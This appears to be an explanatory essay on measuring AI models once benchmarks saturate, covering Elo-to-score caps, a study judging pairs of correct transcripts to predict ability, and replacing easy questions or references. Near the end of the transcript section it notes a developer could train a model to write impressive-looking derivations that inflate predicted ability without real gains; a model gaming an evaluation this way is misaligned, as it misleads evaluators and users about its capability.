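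A fault that all the models share also won't show up in the ratings. If every model left out a warning that a lawyer would include, all of them could lose to the lawyer in GDPval, while their GDPval-AA ratings would stay the same. Replacing human judges with models makes such faults harder to notice, since the judges may have the same faults.

An evaluator could restore the connection to the professionals' work by entering that work as one more competitor. Most comparisons could still be between closely matched models, and the professionals would get a rating through comparisons with weaker models. This rating relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so the evaluator should check that assumption by comparing some of the professionals' work directly with the best models' answers.

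A fixed reporting range can bring the ceiling back. Artificial Analysis combines several tests in its Intelligence Index and converts the Elo rating for one of them, AA-Briefcase, into a score from 0 to 1:

score = (Elo − 500)/2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A model rated 1000 gets 0.25, and every model rated 2500 or higher gets 1. Models rated 2600 and 2900 would both get 1, even though the second should beat the first about 85% of the time. This limit is far away for now, because GPT-5.5 is rated 1000. Artificial Analysis says it may change the conversion as models improve, which would move the limit but make older index scores harder to compare with new ones.

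AA-Briefcase may also have a ceiling. Its overall rating includes simulated matches based on how many rubric checks each submission passes. Two submissions that pass every check would presumably tie in such a match, even if they differed in other ways.

### Comparing how models reach correct answers

Two models that get every question right may still have solved the questions differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether these differences predict how the models will do on harder questions. It uses transcripts, which are full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

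The researchers simulated a saturated benchmark with questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they found the questions that the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They gave a judge pairs of correct transcripts for these questions and asked which transcript in each pair came from the more capable model. They included earlier models with known abilities so that they could convert the verdicts into a prediction of a new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions.

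Ability here is a number estimated from which questions each model gets right, taking the questions' difficulty into account. In science, it ranged from −2.6 for the weakest model from 2023 to 1.8 for the strongest from early 2026. The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Average ability of the earlier models | 1.37 |
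| Judge scores each transcript alone, from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Numerical representation of the text (embedding) | 1.01 |
| Length, wording and number of tool calls | 0.86 |
| Judge compares pairs of transcripts | 0.26 |

Comparing pairs was the best method, with a typical error of about 0.5, against 1.0 for scoring transcripts one at a time. It also cost more, at $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, compared with $2 to $7 for single scores. Part of its advantage may therefore come from using more judgments. But even with a tenth of the questions, for about $6, it beat the simple average in coding and cybersecurity.

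An error of 0.5 is small compared with several years of progress but large compared with the gaps between current models. In science, the eight models from early 2026 differed in ability by only about 0.5, and the typical error for them was also about 0.5. These models would have been hard to rank unless the method's errors were all in the same direction.

The main results also come from an easier situation than full saturation, because weaker models still failed some of the questions. The study removed those failed transcripts but kept the questions. The researchers repeated the test using only questions that every model in the period had answered correctly. The table shows the error of pairwise comparison divided by the error from using the earlier models' average.

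| Subject | Main test | Questions that every model answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The comparisons were no longer better than the simple average in science, but they remained useful in coding and cybersecurity, probably because two agents can solve the same task through very different series of actions. Correct answers to science questions are often short, so there is less to compare.

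The method failed badly on a new kind of model. In early 2025, the first models trained to reason at length before answering were much better at mathematics than their predecessors. A safety team would most want a warning about a sudden jump in capability like this, but judges from late 2024 underestimated all five of the reasoning models tested by 2.1 to 3.0 points on the ability scale. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only reduced the error to 3.37, so unfamiliar text was not the whole problem.

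Companies often hide their models' reasoning, and removing it made the error three to four times as large in science, coding and cybersecurity. The comparisons still beat the simple average for six closed models in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

This method asks the judge to guess which model is more capable, not to measure the quality of an answer, and the signs of a capable model can differ from the merits of its answer. In one example, two models correctly answered a multiple-choice question about quantum mechanics. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's transcript in both orders because it included a full derivation, but the derivation gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2. The judge missed this mistake both times, and missed it again when it scored the transcripts separately and gave each a 6.

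The judge correctly predicted that GLM-5.2 was the more capable model, despite the error in the derivation, but that verdict would be a poor reason to prefer the answer. A student who only needs the right option gains nothing from the longer transcript, and one who studies the derivation will find a mistake in it. A developer could also train a model to write impressive-looking derivations, which might raise its predicted ability without making it better at harder questions.

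### Harder questions and new references

Harder questions measure ability on difficult problems directly, so evaluators don't have to guess it from the style of answers to easy questions. They provide new information because nobody knows in advance which models will solve them.

Removing easy questions from an existing benchmark is a different matter. Artificial Analysis runs all 70 problems of CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, but its index counts only 40. It leaves out 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and one solves 20 of the remaining 40 while the other solves 24:

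| | First model | Second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 problems | 71.4% | 77.1% | 5.7 points |
| Hard 40 problems | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |

The gap is larger on the hard set, but it still comes from the same four problems. Dropping the easy problems has only stretched the scale, as the conversion to Elo did. It also makes the test count for more in an average with other tests, and an evaluator who stopped running the easy problems could spend the savings on new ones. But the score no longer shows whether a later model fails problems that earlier models could solve.

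The firm changed AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, more thoroughly. It removed saturated questions and 600 it had already published, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. The test went from 6,000 questions to 3,000, and the firm warns that the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old.

Writing hard questions takes expert time. At $600 each, the 70 original packages in Son and colleagues' study would cost about $42,000. The new reference solutions also have to be right more often than the models are, or errors in them will soon keep better models from scoring higher.

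When an evaluator compares answers side by side, replacing the reference can work as well as replacing the question. Suppose a second professional spends more time on GDPval's tasks and produces work that beats the original reference 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, models A and B would beat this new reference about 83% and 92% of the time, instead of 95% and 98%. The Elo gap would still be 165 points, but its standard error would fall from about 100 to 54, making the difference clear. The comparison would still measure the models against human work.

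A better reference helps much less when the judge only checks whether an answer matches it. The evaluator would then need a rubric that rewards something beyond the right answer, such as a complete proof or clearly stated assumptions.

Win rates against an old reference and a new one aren't comparable, so progress can't be tracked across the change without linking the two scales. Judging a few models against both references shows how the scales relate. These models should win a fair share of comparisons against each reference, but not nearly all of them, because a model that beats the old reference 98% of the time is little help in measuring how much better the new reference is.
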